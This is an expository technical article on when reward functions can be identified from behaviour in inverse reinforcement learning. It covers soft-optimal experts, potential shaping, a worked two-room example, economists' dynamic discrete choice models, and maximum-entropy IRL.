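# Identifiability of reward and energy functions in inverse reinforcement learning

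## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's behaviour to infer the reward function that the agent is maximising. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the agent might be a driver, a shopper, a mouse in a maze or a piece of software. Researchers call this agent the expert, whatever its skill.

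The same behaviour usually fits many reward functions, so a method can copy an expert perfectly and still return the wrong reward. The reward is identifiable when the behaviour, together with some stated assumptions, leaves only one candidate, or only candidates that differ in harmless ways. Much of the research is about which differences between reward functions are harmless.

### The forward problem

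The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, complete it. The agent accumulates

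r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 received ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value V(s) of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an agent that maximises only this total will typically use a single action in each state. Its choice can also jump when the reward changes slightly. This makes it a poor model of people, whose choices vary. Its behaviour also gives limited information about the reward, because if an expert always takes the same action in a state, we can infer that the action is the best one but not by how much. Most of the modern theory therefore assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness.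 At each step the bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s), where the weight λ is called the temperature. For two actions, the entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same one, 0.50 if it splits them 80 to 20, and 0.69 if it splits them evenly.

Three equations describe the resulting soft-optimal policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

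π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V is now the soft value, which includes the entropy bonus, and Q − V is the soft advantage. An action's probability grows exponentially with its soft advantage, and no action has probability zero.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof for temperature 1. For a fixed state, the soft-optimal action probabilities q(a) maximise Σ q(a)Q(a) − Σ q(a) log q(a), subject to summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q(a) − log q(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier for the constraint. Since 1 + η is the same for every action, q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)). Substituting this into the objective gives the log-sum-exp formula for V. Q and V are each defined in terms of the other,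 but because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. Each reward function therefore leads to one soft-optimal policy, and the inverse problem is to determine how much of the reward function can be recovered from that policy.

The randomness in the expert's choices can be explained in more than one way. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats it as a way to model the expert's mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in which economists reached the same formulas by assuming that the agent makes no mistakes but responds to shocks to its rewards that the observer cannot see. If those shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are the same. Kang proves that no record of states, actions and next states can distinguish the two explanations.

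### The two-room example

The calculations throughout use a small example. Two rooms, A and B, each have the same two buttons. From either room, button 1 always leads to A and button 2 always leads to B. The expert presses button 1 with probability 0.8 in either room. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The unknowns are the four rewards, one for each button in each room.

Given the observed probabilities, the policy equation implies only that Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 2) equals log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, in each room. But Q combines the immediate reward for pressing a button with the value of the next room. The expert may like pressing button 1 regardless of where it leads, or it may like being in room A and press button 1 to get there.

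### Why the exponential of a reward looks like an energy

The output of some methods is called an energy function instead of a reward. The term comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state. Any positive probability density can be written as p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where the constant Z makes the density integrate to one. The energy E is the negative log of the density, up to an additive constant, because adding 5 to E everywhere changes Z but not p.

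The soft-optimal policy already has this form, with −Q(s, a)/λ as the energy of action a in state s. Maximum-entropy methods apply the same form to whole paths through the states. Cao and colleagues write a path's probability as the probability of its starting state, times the probabilities of its transitions, times exp(total reward)/Z. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, possible paths differ in probability only through the exponential, so minus the total reward is an energy for paths. This is why reward and negative energy are often treated as the same thing. For a single action, though, the exponent contains Q, which includes future value as well as the immediate reward r.

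### The inverse problem with perfect data

Real demonstrations are finite and noisy. To see what is possible in principle, Cao and colleagues suppose instead that the observer knows the policy π(a | s), the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), the discount factor and the temperature exactly, and also knows that the expert is soft-optimal. They then ask whether the observer can work out the reward.

The idealisation is mild. A soft-optimal expert eventually tries every action, so if every state can be reached from every other, a long enough record contains each state-action pair as many times as needed. Estimates from counting then converge to the true policy and dynamics. In the two-room example, 10,000 visits to room A give an estimate of the 0.8 probability with a standard error of 0.004. More visits would reduce this error, but no number of visits can show whether the expert likes the button or the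 room.

Estimation recovers the policy from a finite record, and identification recovers the reward from the policy. More data corrects errors in estimation, but more data of the same kind does not help with identification. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, show that the cost function in their problem is in general not identifiable, but they construct an estimator of it whose implied control rule converges to the expert's true one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the two steps separately. It first estimates the expert's policy, then reconstructs one particular reward from it using a least-squares rule. The rule makes the answer unique, but the reward it selects may not be the expert's true reward.

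### Origins

The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this question in 1964, when he asked which performance criteria a given control law is optimal for. He took the simplest case, a linear system with a fixed linear control law, a single control variable, and costs quadratic in the state and the control. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, explained the question's practical importance. Software could already compute the best controller for any stated criterion, but designers didn't know which criterion to use, so they tried one after another until the result looked good. Obermayer and Muckler proposed studying human operators' control behaviour to infer what they were optimising, but their data were inconclusive. They also noted that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under a suitable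 loss function, so the question means little unless we restrict the admissible loss functions.

Later control theorists kept the assumption that the observer knows the control law exactly. According to *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018), Boyd and co-authors showed in 1994 that, under this assumption, finding a quadratic cost reduces to solving a set of linear matrix inequalities. Meanwhile, economists worked on recovering preferences from choices over time. Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labour demand was among the early dynamic cases, and John Rust's 1987 work provided the version with private shocks.

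Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998 and observed that it was ill-posed. Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two assume the whole policy is known, and the third uses sampled trajectories. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell called "degeneracy", is that many rewards are compatible with the policy, always including the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal. They therefore preferred rewards under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They presented this as a heuristic, and it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the expert's.

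### Why a copy of the behaviour is not enough

Reproducing an expert's behaviour does not require recovering the reward. Supervised learning on state-action pairs is enough, as are methods that train a classifier to distinguish the expert from its imitator. Rawat and Rust note that plain imitation does not require assuming that the expert is optimising anything. Inverse reinforcement learning does, so the recovered reward must have some use beyond imitation to justify the extra assumption.

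The clearest benefit of recovering the reward is that it helps predict behaviour under changed conditions. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires in the two-room example, so that button 1 now leads to room B and button 2 to room A. A copy of the old policy still presses button 1 four times in five, and so does an expert who likes the button, but an expert who likes room A switches to button 2. Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules respond to their circumstances, so a model fitted to the old rules will give misleading predictions about the effects of a new economic policy. Cao and colleagues conclude that valid predictions for a changed environment may require the specific rewards that agents face, rather than just any rewards that fit the old behaviour.

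Rawat and Rust describe a real example involving Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data provide almost no evidence of what a lower rate would do. Gillingham and co-authors estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the effects of other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These results depend on having recovered preferences that stay the same when the taxes change.

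Engineers can use a recovered reward to train a new policy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that this policy need not be confined to situations the expert encountered. Demonstrating a task such as driving is often easier than writing down a reward for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

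Other researchers want the reward itself, because it describes what the agent is after. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist studying the motives of a mouse. More recent work sometimes studies language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) treats a model's outputs as demonstrations and infers the objectives that could explain them, and Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to extract the rewards that models learn when developers train them on human feedback. Ambiguity matters most when researchers want the reward itself, because an auditor who picks the wrong reward misreports the model's aims, whereas a driver may not care which of two rewards produced a good route.

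### Grades of success

"Recovering the reward" can mean at least four things, and claims about methods are hard to compare until one knows which is intended.

The strictest goal is to recover the exact reward. Behaviour alone cannot determine it. For example, in a problem that never ends, with discount factor γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q and every V by 10. The differences between them do not change, so the policy does not change either.

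The next target is the reward up to a constant, where all compatible rewards differ only by one number added everywhere. For a soft-optimal expert at a known temperature, this is the best attainable result, and it is nearly always good enough. If the temperature is unknown, the scale is also undetermined, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the policy unchanged. For an expert who simply maximises reward, the scale can never be determined. Amin and Singh study that case with rewards that depend only on the state, and they regard the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as one reward in different units. They call this ambiguity representational and consider it superficial. They are more concerned with experimental ambiguity, where the observed behaviour does not distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

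A weaker demand is that the reward transfer, meaning that it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a stated set. Later work calls such a reward disentangled. The strength of the claim depends on the set. Amin and Singh require agreement in every possible environment, which in their setting leaves only the constant and the scale free, so perfect transfer amounts to the previous grade. If the set is small, a reward can meet the demand and still be wrong in ways that don't change the optimal policy under any of those dynamics.

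The weakest grade requires only that the reward reproduce the observed policy under the observed dynamics. This is easy to achieve without learning anything about motives, by setting the reward to the logarithm of the policy, r(s, a) = log π(a | s). At temperature 1, the soft value is then zero in every state, because the action probabilities sum to one and log 1 is 0. Q therefore equals log π, and the soft-optimal policy is π again. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this reward fits the behaviour as well as the true one does, and Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator. In the two-room example, it attributes the expert's preference entirely to the buttons rather than the rooms. It fits every recorded press, but if the expert was trying to reach room A, its forecast is wrong once someone swaps the wires.

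## Which different rewards produce the same behaviour?

Which rewards produce the same behaviour depends on how the expert chooses actions. An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action is best, which is consistent with a very large set of rewards. A soft-optimal expert also reveals how much better one action is than another, which leaves only one number per state undetermined. In both cases, the behaviour stays the same under potential shaping, which researchers first studied as a way to speed up learning.

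### An expert who always takes the best action

If the expert in the two-room example always presses button 1, this behaviour does not determine the constant or the scale of the reward. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits.

Another option is to give the expert a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for any other action. Any positive reward works in place of 1, as long as it is the same in all states. Cao and colleagues write that any positive reward for the chosen action in each state will do, but this is slightly too broad, because the reward could vary between states. If button 1 gives a reward of 0.01 in room A and 100 in room B, an expert in room A does better to press button 2, move to room B and get the reward of 100 there.

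### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a less obvious change in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked when a designer can add rewards to guide a learning agent without changing which behaviour is optimal. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of how careless additions can go badly wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point.

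The remedy is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for every move from s to s′ the term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, these bonuses sum to zero around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing extra by going around one. With discounting, the first step of any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, so shaping changes the total reward of every path from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence that amount, so its ranking of policies stays the same. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a force field in physics where the energy needed to travel between two points does not depend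 on the route.

The argument does not depend on the dynamics, so it holds in every environment. Klassen adds that Q and V both fall by Φ(s) under any policy, not just the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of optimal.

For a designer, the ideal shaping potential is the optimal value function. Shaping with it makes the optimal value zero in every state, so an agent can choose well by looking at the immediate reward alone. The same kind of shaping is unhelpful to an observer trying to infer an expert's motives. Shaping a soft-optimal expert's true reward with its own soft value gives λ log π(a | s), a trivial reward that only restates the policy.

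### All environments, or just one

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from positive rescaling, potential shaping is the only change to the reward that preserves the optimal policy in every environment and for every original reward.

Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true when we know which transitions are possible, such as the moves between adjacent squares of a grid. They consider only dynamics limited to these transitions, and they require that whenever a state has two possible successors, different actions can lead to them. Potential shaping is then still the only addition that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and every permitted dynamics.

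To see why F must be a potential shaping term, take the original reward to be zero everywhere, so that all policies are optimal. If adding F preserves the set of optimal policies, all policies are also optimal under F, whichever permitted dynamics we choose. The agent's choices then don't affect its return, so every path from a given state s must have the same discounted total of F, which we call W(s). This total is the first step's F plus γ times the total from the next state, so F = W(s) − γW(s′). This is potential shaping with Φ = −W.

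Inverse reinforcement learning usually concerns one expert with one reward in one environment. The converse does not apply there, and many more changes to the reward leave the behaviour the same. Suppose the expert receives a reward of 1 for each arrival in room A and nothing for arriving in room B, so that it always presses button 1. If we add a penalty of 5 for every press of button 2, it still always presses button 1, and the observer sees no difference. The penalty is not a form of potential shaping, though, and the two rewards produce different behaviour once the electrician swaps the wires. Without the penalty, the expert would switch to button 2, which now leads to A, but with it the expert would keep pressing button 1 and stay in B.

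*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. For an expert who always takes the best action, the compatible rewards have a simple form:

r(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − g(s, a)

Here v is any function of the state, and g is zero for the action the expert takes and zero or more for the others. Adding the discounted future value γ Σ P v to both sides shows that the expert's action is optimal under any reward of this form, because the value of action a is then v(s) − g(s, a), which is largest where g is zero. Conversely, any compatible reward has this form, with v as its optimal value function and g as the amount by which each action's value falls short of the best.

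We can infer nothing about v from the expert's behaviour, and only that g is not negative. The two-room problem has four unknown rewards, and an expert who always presses button 1 gives us only two inequalities to constrain them. Gleave and Toyer point out that many differences between compatible rewards change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

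### The soft-optimal expert

A soft-optimal expert's action probabilities show how much worse each action is than the best one. If the expert presses button 1 four times as often as button 2 at temperature 1, the soft advantages of the two buttons differ by log 4, or 1.386. Rescaling the reward therefore now changes the behaviour. Doubling every reward in the two-room example would raise the odds of pressing button 1 from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probability from 0.8 to 0.94. The behaviour still doesn't determine the function v.

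Cao and colleagues state this as their central theorem. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, any discount factor below 1 and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

So each choice of v gives a compatible reward, and there are no others.

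It is easy to see why there are no others. For any soft-optimal expert, λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ Σ P V. Substituting and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Every compatible reward therefore has the required form, with its own soft value V in the place of v.

The other half of the proof must show that an arbitrary v works. Define r by the formula and let V be the soft value that this reward produces. We want to show that V = v. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the scaled difference between them (a new use of the letter g). Putting r into the log-sum-exp equation for V and simplifying gives

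exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′))

The right-hand side is a weighted average, because the action probabilities sum to one. Each term in it is at least exp(γ min g) and at most exp(γ max g). In the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ γ min g, so min g cannot be negative, since γ is below 1. In the state where g is largest, max g ≤ γ max g, so max g cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and V = v. The soft-optimal policy is then exp((Q − V)/λ), which equals π by the formula for r.

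Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy gives only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state. That leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. In a maze with 100 cells and four moves in each, the observer has 300 equations for 400 unknowns. Only one of the 100 free numbers is harmless, since adding c to every v(s) adds the same amount, (1 − γ)c, to every reward.

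The policy contains no information about the soft values of the states, which measure how good it is for the expert to be in one state rather than another. An observer who knew these values as well as the policy could calculate the reward exactly.

Kang states that two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy under the same dynamics and discount factor if and only if they differ by w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′). Here w is the difference between their soft values, and the term is potential shaping with Φ = −w, averaged over the possible next states. So for a soft-optimal expert, unlike one who always takes the best action, potential shaping accounts for all the ambiguity, even in a single environment.

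This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, there is a further ambiguity, because in a fixed environment only the average reward over next states affects behaviour. For example, if a third button led to each room half the time, adding 10 to the reward for landing in A and subtracting 10 for landing in B would not affect how often the expert pressed it. These adjustments would affect it if the electrician then changed the odds.

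### The button reward and the room reward

For the two-room example the theorem gives, in either room s,

r(s, 1) = log 0.8 + v(s) − 0.9 v(A)

r(s, 2) = log 0.2 + v(s) − 0.9 v(B)

The simplest choice is v = 0 in both rooms. Button 1 then has reward log 0.8 = −0.223 and button 2 has reward log 0.2 = −1.609 in either room. If we add 1.609 to both rewards, button 1 has reward 1.386 and button 2 has reward 0. We call this the button reward.

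We can instead choose v so that the reward depends only on the room. The difference r(s, 1) − r(s, 2) is log 4 − 0.9(v(A) − v(B)), which is zero when v(A) − v(B) = log(4)/0.9 = 1.540. Each step in A then gives 1.540 more reward than a step in B. For example, v(A) = 17.635 and v(B) = 16.094 give a reward of 1.540 in A and 0 in B. We call this the room reward. Under it, the advantage of pressing button 1 is 0.9 × 1.540 = 1.386, because the extra reward from being in A comes one step later, and this again makes the odds 4 to 1.

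These are two points on a line. Let the room premium be the extra reward for being in A, and the button premium be the extra reward for pressing button 1. Every compatible reward satisfies

button premium + 0.9 × room premium = 1.386

The room premium, v(A) − v(B), can be any number, positive or negative. An expert who dislikes room A could still press button 1 with probability 0.8 if it liked the button enough, and so could an expert who dislikes the button but strongly wants to be in A.

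### What happens when someone swaps the wires

The rewards on this line produce different behaviour once the electrician swaps the wires, so that button 1 leads to B and button 2 to A. Pressing button 1 still earns the button premium, but it now forgoes the room premium one step later. The log-odds of pressing button 1 become the button premium minus 0.9 times the room premium, which on this line equals 1.386 − 1.8 × room premium.

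| Room premium | Button premium | Chance of pressing button 1, original wiring | Chance of pressing button 1, swapped wiring | Chance of going to room A, swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.000 | 2.286 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0 (button reward) | 1.386 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.770 | 0.693 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.540 (room reward) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3.000 | −1.314 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

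An expert with the button reward goes to room B with probability 0.8 after the swap, and an expert with the room reward goes to room A with probability 0.8. By varying the room premium, we can find a compatible reward that gives any probability strictly between 0 and 1, so even perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour under the original wiring does not narrow the forecast.

This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' result that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics, even though the button reward and the room reward differ only by potential shaping. In their theorem, the shaping term depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. Shaping the room reward this way, with its own soft value as the potential, gives −0.223 for arriving in A and −1.609 for arriving in B. Under the original wiring, arriving in A and pressing button 1 are the same event,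 so we could just as well attach the −0.223 to button 1, which gives the button reward.

After the swap, arriving in A and pressing button 1 are different events. A reward for arriving in A still leads the expert to A, as the theorem guarantees, but a reward for pressing button 1 does not, because it encodes the old wiring. Potential shaping is harmless in a new environment only if we recalculate it there. A reward learned as a function of state and action contains an unknown shaping term computed from the old dynamics, and an observer who does not know v cannot remove it.

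If the observer knew in advance that the reward depends only on the room, the room reward would be the only candidate left, up to a constant. This holds for these two rooms but not for some other environments.

### The same model in economics

Economists had reached much the same conclusion almost two decades earlier using models of dynamic discrete choice, in which private shocks take the place of the entropy bonus. Before each decision, the agent sees a shock εₐ for each action, then takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + εₐ.

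Kang's proof that this is the same model as the soft-optimal expert relies on the fact that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables with unit scale is also a Gumbel variable. A Gumbel variable with location m and unit scale is below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − m))). The largest of several independent ones, with locations m₁, m₂ and so on, is below x only if all of them are, so we multiply their probabilities to get exp(−M exp(−x)), where M = Σ exp(mᵢ). This is a Gumbel distribution with location log M, which gives the log-sum-exp formula without using entropy.

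The choice probabilities follow from an integral. The chance that variable k is the largest is the density of k at x, times the probability that all the others are below x, integrated over x:

∫ exp(mₖ) exp(−x) exp(−M exp(−x)) dx = exp(mₖ)/M

This is the soft-optimal rule. A Gumbel variable's mean is its location plus 0.577, so we set each shock's location to −0.577 to make its mean zero. The expected value of the best action is then log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), the same as the soft value at temperature 1. Both models therefore give the same equation for Q, and so the same policy. A different mean for the shocks would shift every Q by the same constant and leave the choices unchanged.

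The shocks also let us interpret the entropy bonus as the average benefit of choosing actions when their shocks are favourable, rather than as a taste for variety. When the agent takes action a, the shock to that action averages −log π(a | s), because an agent seldom takes an unattractive action unless its shock is unusually good. In the two-room example, the shock to button 2 averages 1.61 when the expert presses it, and the shock to button 1 averages 0.22 when the expert presses that. Weighted by how often the expert presses each button, the average is 0.50, which is exactly the entropy of an 80 to 20 split.

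The equivalence requires the shocks to be independent of one another and over time, given the state and action. If a person's private circumstances persist between decisions, their past choices provide information about their present circumstances that the recorded state does not include. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, find that the ambiguity is larger when shocks persist.

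John Rust showed in 1994 that models of this kind are in general not identified. Magnac and Thesmar showed that if we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the agent's current and future preferences for one reference action in every state, then exactly one set of rewards for the remaining actions fits the data. If we fix them differently, another set of rewards fits equally well. Their proof uses a two-period model and allows any known continuous distribution of shocks, not just the Gumbel.

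If the discount factor and the shock distribution are known, the remaining ambiguity is the reference action's reward, which is one number per state. The function v in Cao and colleagues' result also has one free value per state. Kang accordingly credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that potential shaping is the only ambiguity, and Cao and colleagues with stating this explicitly for soft-optimal experts. In the economists' formulation, a possible remedy is to assume the reward of one "anchor" action in each state.

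Magnac and Thesmar also show that behaviour determines the difference in expected value between two plans, even when the reference action's rewards are unknown. The first plan takes action i now and the reference action next time, the second takes the reference action both times, and both behave optimally from then on. In the two-room example, with button 2 as the reference, the first plan earns the button premium now and the room premium one step later, discounted by 0.9. The difference is therefore button premium + 0.9 × room premium, which we already know is 1.386. The data don't determine how this sum divides between the button and the room.

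The discount factor is not identified either. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Charles Manski that any dynamic model of this kind produces the same observable behaviour as one in which the agent ignores the future. The button reward, for example, has the same soft value in both rooms, so the expert would make the same choices with a discount factor of 0.9, 0.5 or 0. The theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that the discount factor is known, so an observer who does not know it faces more ambiguity than the theorem allows for.

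### Larger and continuous state spaces

The theorem of Cao and colleagues covers finite sets of states and actions, though they expected it to extend to continuous problems with some technical care. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a version for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones such as a car's position and speed. The problems it covers last a fixed number of steps, and both the reward and the potential can change from step to step. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that two rewards lead to the same distribution of soft-optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from differences in situations that the expert encounters with probability zero.

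That exception is needed because the expert may be unable to reach some states from where it starts. The rewards we assign to those states don't affect the recorded behaviour. In a continuous space, changing the reward at a single point also has no effect if the expert has no chance of landing exactly there.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also describe potential shaping without a formula. An added reward is potential shaping exactly when, for an agent that receives only that reward, no action is ever better than another, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. The expert's choices cannot be used to infer anything about such a reward because they do not affect how much of it the expert expects to collect.

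In practice, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance, traffic and road type, and estimate the weights. Some combinations of weights may then be impossible to determine from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these are the directions in which the expert's optimal value, as a function of the weights, has no curvature. The directions don't depend on the true weights, so a researcher who knows the dynamics can find them using any trial weights, before collecting demonstrations. In the two-room example, with one weight for pressing button 1 and one for being in room A, the undetermined direction raises the room weight by 1 and lowers the button weight by 0.9.

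## Does the maximum-entropy assumption remove the ambiguity?

Most current methods descend from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Many policies can match the same summary of an expert's behaviour, and the maximum-entropy assumption selects one of them. Many rewards still explain that policy, so the assumption does not remove the ambiguity in the reward, although researchers often present it as the solution.

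### Many policies fit the data, and many rewards fit each policy

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) built on an idea of Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The expert's expected total reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, called feature counts. A learner with the same feature counts as the expert therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

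Ziebart and colleagues saw two ambiguities in this approach: a policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies can have the same feature counts. The two-room example shows the second. Let one feature count presses of button 1 and the other count steps spent in room A, both discounted by 0.9 per step. Our expert, starting in room B, has expected counts of 8 and 7.2. Another agent picks a button at random at the start, button 1 with probability 0.8 or button 2 with probability 0.2, and presses it for ever. Its expected counts are also 8 and 7.2.

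The principle of maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues took from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, selects the most random distribution that satisfies the constraints. The agent that chooses once has a total entropy of 0.50. The expert who chooses afresh at every step has a discounted total of 5.0, the highest possible with these counts, so the principle selects the expert's actual policy. Selecting this policy does not determine whether the expert likes the button or the room.

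### The path model

The 2008 method applies the principle to whole paths, starting with deterministic dynamics. Let f(τ) be the vector of feature totals along a path τ, and let f̃ be the expert's average. We maximise −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ p(τ) = 1. With multipliers θ and η for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + η = 0

and therefore

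p(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The product θ·f(τ) has the form of a total reward, so we can read the multipliers θ as reward weights and −θ·f(τ) as the path's energy. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and paths with higher rewards are exponentially more likely.

To find θ, we maximise the average log-likelihood of the expert's paths, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is the model's expected feature total, so

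∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ p(τ) f(τ)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. At the maximum the counts match, and the learner performs as well as the expert under the true weights. Because this guarantee holds whatever the true weights are, good performance is not evidence that θ is right.

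Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, claim that the maximum-entropy approach leads to unique reward parameters and so resolves the reward ambiguity. The distribution p is unique, because entropy is strictly concave, but θ need not be. If some direction w gives the same w·f(τ) for every possible path, moving θ along w changes every path's reward equally, and Z cancels the change, so p stays the same.

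The undetermined direction in the two-room example is of this kind. Each press of button 1 puts the expert in room A at the next step, so the discounted room count is always 0.9 times the button count, plus 1 if the path starts in A. Raising the room weight by some amount and lowering the button weight by 0.9 times that amount therefore leaves the relative probabilities of all paths from the same starting room unchanged. θ is unique only if the features satisfy a rank condition, which the maximum-entropy assumption does not guarantee.

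### Shaping disappears from a path's energy

The same thing happens with any potential Φ. As the earlier cancellation showed, shaping changes the total reward of a T-step path by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the path's length and its first and last states. The path's energy changes by the opposite amount. If all the paths we compare have the same first state, last state and length, their energies shift by the same amount and their probabilities stay the same. Without discounting, this holds even if the paths differ in length.

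The maximum-entropy assumption still leaves much about the reward ambiguous in Ziebart and colleagues' own data. They recorded 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and extracted about 13,000 trips on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They treated each trip's destination as a state where costs stop. Suppose we give every segment an arbitrary altitude, then charge drivers for each metre they climb and refund them for each metre they descend. Every route from the airport to the stadium has the same net charge, so we cannot tell from any number of such trips whether drivers face these charges.

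The charges don't affect route planning on this map, because they cancel on every remaining route even if the city closes a road. But they change the cost of individual moves, which matters when the goal is to learn what drivers dislike. Paths that end in different states give some information about the potential, and results on fixed-horizon identification use it.

### When the model can buy luck

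With random dynamics, a path depends on chance as well as on the agent's choices. The 2008 paper handles this by multiplying each path's weight by its transition probabilities:

p(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / Z(θ)

Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation. It assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every random outcome.

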